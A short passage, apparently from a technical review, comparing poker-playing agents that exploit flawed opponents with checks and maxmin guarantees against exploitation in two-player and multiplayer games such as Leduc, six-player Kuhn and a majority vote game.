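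Other agents learn to exploit weak play without such a limit. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a two-player poker agent that uses all its previous hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds a hand from flawed opponents, twice as much as an agent trained only against earlier versions of itself. It also did well against flawed opponents it had not met in training, and stayed close to break-even against equilibrium play. Only test results support its safety, as with the adaptive agent that Caen and colleagues tested on the same game.

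With three or more players, the closest result is Li and Huang's check on refinements made during play, which limits deviation gain but not vulnerability. In six-player Kuhn poker, the standard refinement method raised the largest deviation gain by more than 0.02 antes in 36% of updates, and the check rejected all of these. The check took about 27 seconds per update, compared with 170 minutes for the refinement itself.

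An agent could instead compute its worst-case payoff directly in any multiplayer game that is small enough. But no strategy guarantees more than the maxmin payoff. In the majority vote game, a fair coin guarantees −½. An agent that chooses 1 with probability 0.6 earns about 0.002 a round against two opponents who choose 0 with probability 0.49, but its guarantee falls to −0.6.
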